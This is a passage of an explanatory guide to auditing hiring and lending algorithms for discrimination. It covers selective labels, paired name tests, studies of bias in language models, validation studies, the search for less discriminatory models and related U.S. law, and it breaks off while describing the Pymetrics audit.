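Testing a new model only on past borrowers can give a plausible but wrong measure of its fairness. Suppose a lender used to approve only exceptionally strong applicants from group B. The new model appears fair because it approves 95% of the past borrowers who repaid in each group. But the lender has no repayment records for group B's ordinary creditworthy applicants, so the test cannot show whether the new model rejects them.

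There are several partial remedies:

- **Estimating the missing outcomes.** *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes using a second model to predict them. The result depends on how well that model works for people unlike those the lender approved. In the first example, 61% of group A's rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with 33% of group B's. If the second model predicts 50% for both, the estimated true positive rates are 92% and 86%, a gap that does not exist.
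- **Approving some rejected applicants at random.** If the lender gave loans to 121 of group B's 2,421 rejected applicants and 40 repaid, the estimated true positive rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The lender would have 81 additional defaults, and those borrowers would have damaged credit records. Small loans reduce the harm, but people may repay a small loan more easily than the one they asked for.
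- **Using records from other lenders.** A rejected applicant may have borrowed elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues' data recorded default on any account, not only on one lender's loans. This helps only for people who obtained credit from someone, and a higher interest rate elsewhere may itself have caused some of the defaults.

It is harder to find out how rejected applicants would have performed in hiring than in lending. A rejected applicant may have succeeded at another company, but in a different job with a different manager, so that success is weaker evidence of how they would have done in the original job. An employer could hire some lower-scoring applicants at random, but each hire would be a much larger commitment than a small loan. For most employers, selection rates will remain the most reliable metric, along with tests of whether the score predicts performance among the people they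 hired.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Error rates calculated from biased performance ratings may look equal even when groups are treated unequally. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes how Sariola and colleagues analyzed data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. When they adjusted the data so that each age group had the same rate of positive outcomes, the resulting models appeared unbiased by conventional metrics. After they corrected biased outcomes in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained, and in some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction.

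## Testing with invented or altered applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of an application with the same income, debts and address but different names. If the system's decisions differ, the cause is either the name or chance. Even complete records of real decisions cannot show why one group fared worse than another, because the groups may also differ in income, credit history or address, and an auditor can adjust only for what the lender recorded. A paired test also doesn't require the auditor to know who would have repaid or to estimate anyone's race.

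Paired applications can also match more closely when software makes the decision. A recruiter would probably notice the same résumé under two names, but a program that scores each file separately can process both.

### How to run a paired test

1. **Build the base applications.** They should resemble the applications the system handles and include borderline cases, because a name is unlikely to change the answer for someone who is clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. The auditor can invent applicants or adapt real ones, as Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did with freelancers' profiles from a European online marketplace.
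2. **Vary one signal.** If the signal is a name, the auditor needs many names, so that the result does not depend on the associations of one or two. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.
3. **Add a placebo.** The auditor submits some applications twice without changes, and in others replaces one White name with another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite research in which models answered identical requests differently. If the placebo changes as many answers as the real test, only a consistent direction in the real test would indicate bias.
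4. **Submit both versions.** They should go through the same system with the same settings, and the auditor should record the score and rank as well as the decision.
5. **Compare the answers within each pair.**

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to a résumé screen:

| | Black-named version advances | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named version advances** | 450 | 50 |
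| **White-named version rejected** | 20 | 480 |

The White-named versions advance 50% of the time and the Black-named versions 47%, a gap of 3 percentage points. All of the gap comes from the 70 pairs with different answers. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain a split as uneven as 50 to 20:

χ² = (|50 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (50 + 20) = 12.0

The result is above 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for this test, so the gap is statistically significant. The 95% range for the gap is 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the auditor had treated the applications as coming from 2,000 unrelated people, the range would have been −1.4 to 7.4 points, and the test would have been inconclusive. When several pairs apply for the same job, the responses they get may be related, so the auditor should calculate the range by resampling whole jobs rather than individual pairs.

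### What the method found at large employers

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 invented applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The researchers also gave the two applications in a pair different schools and work histories, assigned at random so that the differences would balance out. They left a day or two between pairs to make the test harder for employers to notice.

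Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. After correcting for the number of companies they tested, Kline and colleagues identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants. Overall, employers contacted men and women at almost equal rates, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

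These results describe each employer's whole process up to the first contact, including any software, so they cannot show whether a program or a recruiter caused the gap. The racial gap varied little between employers whose hiring websites ran on different outside companies' software, so Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers. That comparison would miss a bias shared by all the algorithms. The experiment also could not detect bias in the scoring of personality tests and similar assessments, because the researchers gave answers that would pass.

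A later comparison also suggests that shared software had little influence on these decisions. Bommasani and colleagues found that the number of applicants rejected by every employer in this experiment was about what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. Among real applicants screened by Pymetrics, rejection by every employer was more common than chance would predict.

Kline and colleagues argue that an employer influenced by the race a name suggests has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever its motive. They are less sure that such statistical evidence would win a lawsuit on its own, but think it could help regulators choose which companies to investigate.

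### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now ask a large language model to read a résumé and recommend a decision. Early experiments on these models produced conflicting results. Keita and colleagues report that Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to jobs and found that they favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

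Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the same test to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings, with identical education and work history but a distinctively Black or White name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared men with women. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

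| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant racial gap. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. A preference in either direction treats equally qualified people differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the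 older bias. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and it included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

Keita and colleagues instead tested salary estimates and found an advantage for men. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. Differences by race were less consistent.

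The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The researchers might describe a man as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe men and women. They therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, varying the description separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the ordinary role, but in only one in the senior role. An auditor who ran only the first experiment could easily have attributed to the name an effect that came largely from the description.

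### Language models as loan underwriters

Early mortgage tests stated the applicant's race outright. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Bowen and colleagues turned 1,000 real mortgage records into 6,000 test applications with different races and credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo's decisions on these applications showed racial disparities.

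More recent work signals race indirectly. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income and loan, but with a Black name on one and a White name on the other. They found no racial difference in its approvals or confidence, and two other models gave similar results.

Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead of the name and found large gaps in denial rates. They took real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one they made a second version set in a mostly White area with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small models. Three denied the minority-area versions significantly more often in most comparisons. The average gap was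 12.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of it adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York with Llama-3.1-8B.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions but a clear one in its explanations. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. Applicants can't tell from "Other" what to fix or dispute, as they could from "insufficient cash". Auditors who compare only approvals would miss this difference in explanations.

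### Why the results conflict

Three of these experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, and each reached a different result:

| Experiment | What changed | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Job interview | Black names favoured by 3.01 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Mortgage | No racial gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Mortgage | Minority areas denied 12.0 points more often |

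Part of the explanation is how each study signals race. A name suggests race only indirectly, and may also suggest social class or education. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex, which supports treating names mainly as signals of race and sex. But recruiters and models may interpret names differently. When Keita and colleagues tested whether four models recognised the groups, the models almost always identified the Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Agarwal and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, stated the percentage of minority residents in the area. Few lenders would knowingly give their model that figure, so the experiment shows what a model may do with such information more than what lenders' systems do now.

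Other information in the prompt can also affect the results. Tripathy and Buckmann included a credit score. Agarwal and colleagues had none to include, and they acknowledge that the missing information may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. In hiring, Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps, but their postings gave only the employer, job title, location and date, so the result may not carry over to more detailed prompts.

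Instructions meant to narrow a gap can also widen it. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, its average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap from 12.0 to 14.1.

Results also depend on whether the system ranks applicants or judges them one at a time. If a model scores two versions of a résumé 81.0 and 80.6 and the pass mark is 70, both pass. If a recruiter opens only the top 50 files and dozens of applicants score between 80 and 81, the same difference could lose someone an interview. The difference can also change or reverse between versions of a model, so a result applies only to the model version tested.

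### Two tools for applicant tracking systems

Employers use software called applicant tracking systems to collect, search and often rank job applications. Two proposals from August 2026 would automate counterfactual testing of these systems, which means changing a signal of group membership and checking whether the result changes.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to write résumés. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. One model writes résumés without any identity, some suited to the job and some not, and then adds signals of characteristics such as sex, age or disability. Another program ranks the résumés by similarity to the job description. The tool calculates nine metrics and marks each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". Including unsuitable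 candidates is useful because a biased system may promote weak candidates from one group as well as reject strong candidates from another.

The demonstration of the tool used five jobs, 100 invented candidates and nine altered versions of each résumé. Of the 90 results, 86 were passes and none was a fail. The design makes these passes hard to interpret.

Most versions of the application changed several signals at once. One combined a woman's name of North African origin, a long commute, knowledge of Arabic and a disability. If the extra language raised the score and the disability lowered it, the two effects could cancel out.

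The tool also ranks each version only against other résumés with the same alterations. Suppose three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.785, and the system takes 0.02 off any woman's score. The female versions of their résumés score 0.78, 0.77 and 0.765 and keep the same order when ranked among themselves, so the shortlist measures show no change. The drop of 0.02 is also within the tool's limit for a pass. But if all six people applied for the same job and the recruiter opened the top three files, all three would be men's. This did not happen in the demonstration, where the average score changes were slightly positive and much smaller than 0.02, but the tool could miss it elsewhere.

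Finally, the language model may accidentally change a candidate's qualifications while adding the signals. The proposed check compares the ranking program's scores before and after the alteration, but the tool uses that same difference to measure bias, so the check cannot distinguish an accidental change in qualifications from unfair treatment. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration and say the method needs repeated trials before anyone relies on it for legal purposes.

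Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing real decisions one at a time. The tool, AI Bias Firewall, changes a person's protected characteristics and any listed proxies to those of the advantaged group, then scores the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the tool flags the case for human review. A rejected applicant could then learn what changed the result, which a table of selection rates cannot show.

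Barach tested the tool on census income records and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, not on an applicant tracking system. The models were simple ones that Barach had trained to use protected characteristics directly. In the census data, changing those characteristics altered 8.0% of decisions, including 0.9% that went from rejection to acceptance. The tool's measure of bias identified the altered decisions very accurately, but this is weak evidence that it detects discrimination, because Barach used the same rescoring to define which decisions counted as biased.

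After Barach corrected every flagged decision in the census data, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The correction did not change features such as education and working hours, which differed between women and men.

### What a paired test can miss

The same problem affects any test that changes only a name. Pymetrics scores people on how they play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Changing an applicant's name would not change the gameplay data, so the system would pass a name test. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of its positions. A paired name test can detect disparate treatment, but passing it does not rule out disparate impact.

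An auditor can extend the method by varying features that may act as proxies, such as a gap in work history. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language style affected hiring evaluations consistently across the models it tested. Outsiders can also make such comparisons. One comparison of loan prices led to scrutiny of the online lender Upstart. These tests show that a system responds to a feature, but not whether the employer or lender has a good reason to use it.

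Invented applicants may also differ from real ones, which affects the size of the measured gap. Suppose a tool advances borderline men 20 percentage points more often than borderline women and treats everyone else equally. If 10% of the test applications are borderline, the overall gap is 2 points, but if half are, it is 10 points. Altering a random sample of the deployer's own applications gives a better estimate of the gap among real applicants, but some altered applications may be implausible, such as a résumé that pairs a man's name with a degree from a women's college.

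Most of the language model experiments tested a model on its own, while an employer or lender uses a product built around one. The product may delete names before scoring, add its own instructions or pass the score to a person. It therefore needs its own test, whether or not the model alone shows a gap. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a second language model could rewrite the instructions so that a previously even-handed model became biased against Black names, even though the new instructions did not explicitly ask for bias. An employer or lender that changes its instructions should therefore repeat the test.

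Despite these limits, the method can test for bias against groups that other audits cannot assess. An employer with 12 Black applicants a year cannot learn much from their selection rate, but an auditor can create thousands of test applications for that employer's system. Employers also rarely know which applicants are disabled. In an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024), which Keita and colleagues describe, adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it.

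A paired test is most useful alongside selection rates. If women advance less often than men but changing the name makes no difference, the auditor should look for features that differ between the real male and female applicants, such as employment gaps or test scores.

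## Deciding whether a disparity is justified and whether a fairer model exists

Suppose an audit finds that a résumé screen advances fewer women, and paired tests trace the gap to employment breaks. The employer may still be allowed to use the screen if those breaks predict how well people do the job and no other screen would work as well with a smaller gap.

### Validating a hiring tool

An employer usually shows that a tool is job-related through a validation study, which tests whether the tool measures something the job requires. For some tests the connection is direct, as when a typist takes a typing test. A score that software calculates from a résumé or a video needs statistical evidence of a connection to the job.

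Suppose a warehouse operator scores 200 packers when it hires them and counts their packing errors six months later. It hides the scores from supervisors, who might otherwise treat high scorers better. If the higher-scoring half made 4 errors per 1,000 parcels and the lower-scoring half made 7, the score predicts packing accuracy, which matters for the job. If both halves made about 5, the operator has little basis for rejecting low scorers. The study also has to include some low scorers. If the operator hired only people who scored above 80, the results cannot show how someone who scored 60 would have done.

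Most bias audits don't include a validation study. New York City's law requires only rates and ratios, and a validation study needs months of performance records from more people than many employers hire. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which draws on a survey of 18 vendors' public statements, reports that many vendors adjust their tools until no disparate impact remains, so that their clients never have to prove validity. But the absence of disparate impact doesn't show that a tool is valid, because picking applicants at random would also have no disparate impact.

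A validation study can mislead too. A model that is wrong about everyone in a minority group making up 5% of applicants can still be 95% accurate overall. If the study measures performance by managers' reviews, it may show only that the tool predicts biased reviews. A tool validated in a city may fail in a rural area. An auditor should ask for separate results for each group, an outcome that does not depend on a manager's opinion, and data from a workplace similar to the one where the tool will be used. If the scores predict well for one group and badly for another, the developer probably needs more varied inputs and training data, because adjusting the selection rates would not improve the predictions.

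Machine learning raises a further problem because developers build these models to predict a recorded outcome, so most will show some predictive validity. Brookings gives the example of a résumé model that rewards playing lacrosse. Team sports may be linked to teamwork, but lacrosse players also tend to be affluent white men. Brookings considers it unclear whether a correlation like this can justify a disparate impact if nobody can explain it.

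The federal government now disputes how much proof an employer needs. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has adverse impact must conduct a formal validation study, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion against those guidelines. The opinion treats common selection procedures, such as graduation requirements and blind auditions, as presumptively job-related, according to the National Law Review. A machine-learned score may not count as a common procedure.

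According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for disparate impact because the opinion does not have the force of law. An employer that drops validation would have little evidence to offer if a court applied the older standard.

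### Showing a business need in lending

Lenders usually find this step easier, because they need to predict repayment and have records of it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) compares the legal standards. The Fair Housing Act standard requires the practice to be necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, which is stricter wording than ECOA's "legitimate business need." Since the CFPB changed its ECOA regulation, a borrower would have to argue from the statute and past court decisions.

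Lenders justify disparities in a business justification memo, which they often write for regulators. A participant in the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues said the memo lists the model's variables, performance and test results, along with any fairer models the lender found and why it did or didn't adopt them. Some lenders argue that a fairer model would reduce profits. Others argue that Black applicants have lower credit scores because their observed default rate is higher. Lenders also argue that their practice is standard in the industry, but this argument is weak because a whole industry can use models that are more discriminatory than necessary.

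A model that predicts default well may still have an equally good alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that calling a model "necessary" makes little sense if the lender could have found such an alternative with reasonable effort.

### Why equally accurate models can differ in disparity

A model can distribute its mistakes in many ways. Suppose a lender tests two models on 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 60 people would repay and 40 would default.

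| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70 (55 repay, 15 default) | 59 (50 repay, 9 default) |
| Women approved | 44 (42 repay, 2 default) | 55 (47 repay, 8 default) |
| Total approved | 114 (97 repay, 17 default) | 114 (97 repay, 17 default) |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 |

If the loans are the same size, the lender earns the same from both models. Model 1 approves more men whose ability to repay is in doubt, while model 2's mistakes are spread more evenly between men and women. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either one.

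Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance. The same program can produce different models if it starts from a different random number or learns from a different sample of the records. Developers also make choices that have no single right answer, such as which inputs to include and how to fill in missing data.

Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, though the improvement may be small. A model that makes few mistakes has few errors to redistribute between groups. Developers also can't easily predict which changes will help, and each attempt takes time and money.

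### Searching for an alternative

A thorough search has five steps:

1. **Set the rules.** The developer records the current model's performance and disparity, then decides how much performance the company would give up. All models should approve the same share of applicants overall, because approving more people can raise the impact ratio without making the model any fairer.
2. **Remove one input at a time.** The developer retrains the model without each input in turn. If dropping the length of time at the current address raises the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.82 and barely changes performance, the lender has found a candidate.
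3. **Train many more candidates.** These can use different combinations of inputs, model settings, training samples and random starting points.
4. **Choose within the tolerance.** The developer discards models that perform too poorly and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest.
5. **Test the choice on new data.** The developer checks the chosen model on records that played no part in the search, and documents the rejected models.

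Many lenders stop after the second step, which covers few of the possibilities. A model with 20 inputs has only 20 versions with one input missing, but more than a million possible combinations of inputs. Removing one input may also achieve little if others carry the same information. If a lender drops ZIP code but keeps the distance to the nearest branch, that distance may still reveal much about the neighbourhood. The independent monitor of the online lender Upstart instead searched every subset of the inputs to Upstart's model.

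### How lenders search in practice

The interviews by Black and colleagues give the most detailed account of these searches. The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35 from dozens of organisations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for vendors or other third parties, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. Interviews lasted up to an hour, and the questions varied by role. They found many participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the study can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

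Lenders review a model's inputs by asking whether each variable is "intuitively related to credit worthiness" and then measuring how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. The later steps, testing for bias and searching for alternatives, vary more. One engineer doubted having seen two institutions do them "exactly the same way".

Most participants relied mainly on removing inputs one at a time, though several considered this inadequate for complex models. A few described broader searches with a performance tolerance of 1% to 2%.

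Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. A separate fair lending team runs the tests, and at some firms the builders cannot see the results. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders would be told to change the model but wouldn't know how. The two teams then went back and forth. This separation makes it harder for someone to put race into a model, but it keeps developers from seeing the information they need to reduce disparities. Some firms now let one team finish the best-performing model and then test it for disparities.

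A change that helps one group can hurt another. If dropping an input raises the approval rate for Black applicants but lowers it for women, the lender has to decide which gap matters more. One engineer described working with a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, while much of the research covers only two or four groups.

### How much performance to give up

The tolerance often determines which model is chosen. Lenders commonly measure performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

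Suppose a search produces three models, and A is the one the lender would otherwise use:

| Model | AUC | Loss compared with A | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | None | 0.78 |
| B | 0.778 | 0.26% | 0.86 |
| C | 0.770 | 1.28% | 0.91 |

With a relative tolerance of zero, the AUC must be at least 0.780, so the lender can choose only A, which fails the four-fifths rule. With a tolerance of 1%, the minimum is 0.780 × 0.99, or 0.7722. The lender can then choose A or B, and B has the smaller disparity. With a tolerance of 2%, the minimum is 0.7644, all three models qualify, and the lender would choose C.

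The lender also has to say what the percentage refers to. If "1%" meant an AUC drop of 0.01 instead of 1% of the baseline, the minimum would be 0.770 and C would qualify.

The difference between A and B is tiny. Out of 1,000 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, A ranks 780 correctly and B ranks 778. The difference may also be due to chance. In a test on 10,000 borrowers of whom 1,000 defaulted, chance alone could move a measured AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction. Comparing two models on the same borrowers is more precise, but a difference of 0.002 could still disappear in another sample.

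Even so, a former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies were "0 change", meaning they accepted no loss of performance. A vendor's employee said modelers would argue that an AUC difference of 0.000001 was meaningful. Another participant pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A lender that did this could reject model C as too weak at an AUC of 0.770, yet keep using model A until its AUC fell to about 0.76.

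Business staff usually decide both how large a loss to accept for a fairer model and which model to use. The fair lending team can only advise. One engineer said that an executive may decide that a fairer model is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Participants wanted regulators to specify how large a loss firms should accept, but a fixed limit might discourage firms that are willing to accept more.

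The law doesn't set a number either. Black, Koepke and colleagues found that some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". A strict reading of "equally effective" could exclude model B, while "comparably effective" would probably include it. Courts have accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs but have rejected expensive ones. In cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that an alternative must be equally effective after accounting for cost and ease of administration.

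People also disagree about who should search for a fairer model. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires the plaintiff in an employment case to demonstrate the alternative, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants to keep that burden on plaintiffs. Black, Koepke and colleagues would require companies to show that they had made a reasonable search before deployment, because companies have the data and already compare models. A common objection is that a company could never finish searching, since one more attempt might always find a better model.

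### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines whether a lender can defend a disparity by arguing that accuracy makes it unavoidable. The earlier example of a lender with 10,000 applicants in each group illustrates the paper's argument. That lender approved 15,300 of the 17,000 people who would repay and 805 of the 3,000 who would default, with selection rates of 85.3% for one group and 75.8% for the other.

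A lender that knew everyone's outcome in advance could approve all 8,000 repayers in group B and 8,000 of the 9,000 in group A, an 80% selection rate for each. It would approve more repayers than the real lender and no defaulters. Accuracy and equal selection rates therefore conflict only when a model is close to perfect. If performance is the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved, the conflict begins at 0.94 in this example, and the real lender reaches only 0.63.

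This refutes the claim that a better model is mathematically impossible, but it does not show that the lender could build one, because real lenders cannot know future outcomes.

Finding the best model can also be impractical. Laufer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they proved that a company with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a company whose model was within that amount of the best would be safe from a plaintiff with a slightly better one.

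Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the objection that a search never ends. Their method tells a developer when another round of retraining is no longer worth the cost. A simplified version works like this:

- The developer has trained 60 models by the same random process, and the best has a gap in selection rates of 6 percentage points.
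- With 95% confidence, the next model has less than about a 5% chance of beating it.
- The gap cannot shrink by more than 6 points, so the expected gain from one more model is below 6 × 0.05, or 0.3 points.
- If the company has decided that a gain of 0.3 points is not worth the cost of training another model, it can stop and show its calculation to a court.

The full method uses a more cautious limit, so the developer can check after every model without invalidating the result. Hays and colleagues tested it on three public datasets, including mortgage records, with three common types of model. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the expected gain from each new one was only hundredths of a percent.

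Those models learned from samples of 3,000 records, while large lenders may use millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining. The certification also covers only the process that the developer repeated, so a company that retrained the same model 1,000 times may have missed a better one with different inputs.

### Whether the gain holds for new applicants

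Laufer and colleagues tested how much of a selected model's advantage is luck. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, sampled up to 100 at a time, selected the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records, and measured its disparity on another. They repeated this 2,000 times and compared each selected version with the average version.

In the Adult dataset, where the models predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the reductions held on new data:

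| Type of model | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | No significant change |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | Worse |
| Random forest, new training samples | −1.0 point | Better |
| Random forest, new random starts | −0.6 points | Better |

In the German Credit dataset, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Retraining can therefore reduce disparity without loss of performance, but a company cannot assume that it will.

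The search also often rejected the candidate that turned out to be fairest. With new random starts, the model it chose had the smallest gap on the new data only 30% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a company just because it once rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory.

Plaintiffs face the same problem. Someone with the lender's old records and a list of its recent applicants could write a rule that approves every past borrower who repaid and every recent applicant. On those records the rule would have perfect accuracy and no disparity, but be useless for deciding on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to consider how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future. A simple model similar to the lender's own is more convincing than a complex one fitted to the evidence.

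### The dispute over using race data

A developer must measure or estimate race to choose the model with the smallest racial gap, but people dispute how far that information may influence the model. A lender that used race as an input would risk a claim of disparate treatment. There is more disagreement about using race during training to reduce the gap, and about comparing finished models by race before choosing one.

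Many lenders believe that the ban on disparate treatment bars them from using protected data at any point in model building. The Department of Justice makes a related argument about hiring, saying that the EEOC's guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination" because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. By this reasoning, an employer that chose model B over model A to help more Black applicants pass might be making a decision because of race.

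The opposing argument is that no applicant has a right to the first model a company happened to train. If models A and B predict equally well and neither receives race as an input, each treats applicants with identical files the same way. Black and colleagues reject the lenders' restrictive reading. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders also dispute the Justice Department's opinion, arguing that Supreme Court decisions allow both bans to operate together.

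Both sides cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The former leaders object that the Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence. The majority ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the majority also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. That supports searching for alternatives before deployment more than it supports switching models after applicants have their results. *Ricci* was an employment case, so it is less certain how it applies to credit.

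Some companies compromise by limiting how they use protected characteristics. Brookings found that some hiring vendors use them to identify and remove inputs that contribute to a disparity, but do not give them to the finished model. One lender's lawyers approved a search for fairer models that used demographic data only to measure models after training. These approaches probably carry less legal risk than using race during training, but they may also reduce disparities less. An engineer whose firm had trained models against each other to remove bias called that method "way more impactful" than dropping one input at a time.

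## Systems that passed a check and were later found to disadvantage a group

A company usually looks for a fairer model only after a test finds a disparity, so if the test misses the disparity, the company may never look. The best evidence of how this happens comes from systems that passed a documented check and were later measured again.

This section covers systems with a favourable result on record that, according to later evidence, disadvantaged a group. That evidence may be a measurement calculated from the system's decisions or prices, or an unproven allegation like those that began the lawsuit against the software vendor Workday. It may also be a court finding or a settlement, which ends a dispute, often without an admission of wrongdoing.

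The two best-documented cases are Pymetrics' hiring assessments and Upstart's lending model. In both, the later evidence of disadvantage comes from measurements, not court findings. The famous cases of Amazon and HireVue don't qualify. Amazon discovered the bias in its own résumé tool, which no auditor had passed. HireVue passed a narrow audit, but no published measurement of the audited assessments seems to contradict the result.

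### What the Pymetrics audit tested

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Pymetrics built its models and how the Northeastern team audited them. For each model, 50 to 100 of a client's high-performing employees played a set of games. The model learned how their play differed from that of other people in Pymetrics' database.

Pymetrics then tested the model on a third set of people, which it called the "bias group". This usually contained more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race, with an equal proportion from each group. Pymetrics said it deployed a model only if the lowest group pass rate was at least 0.8 times the highest at two cutoffs.

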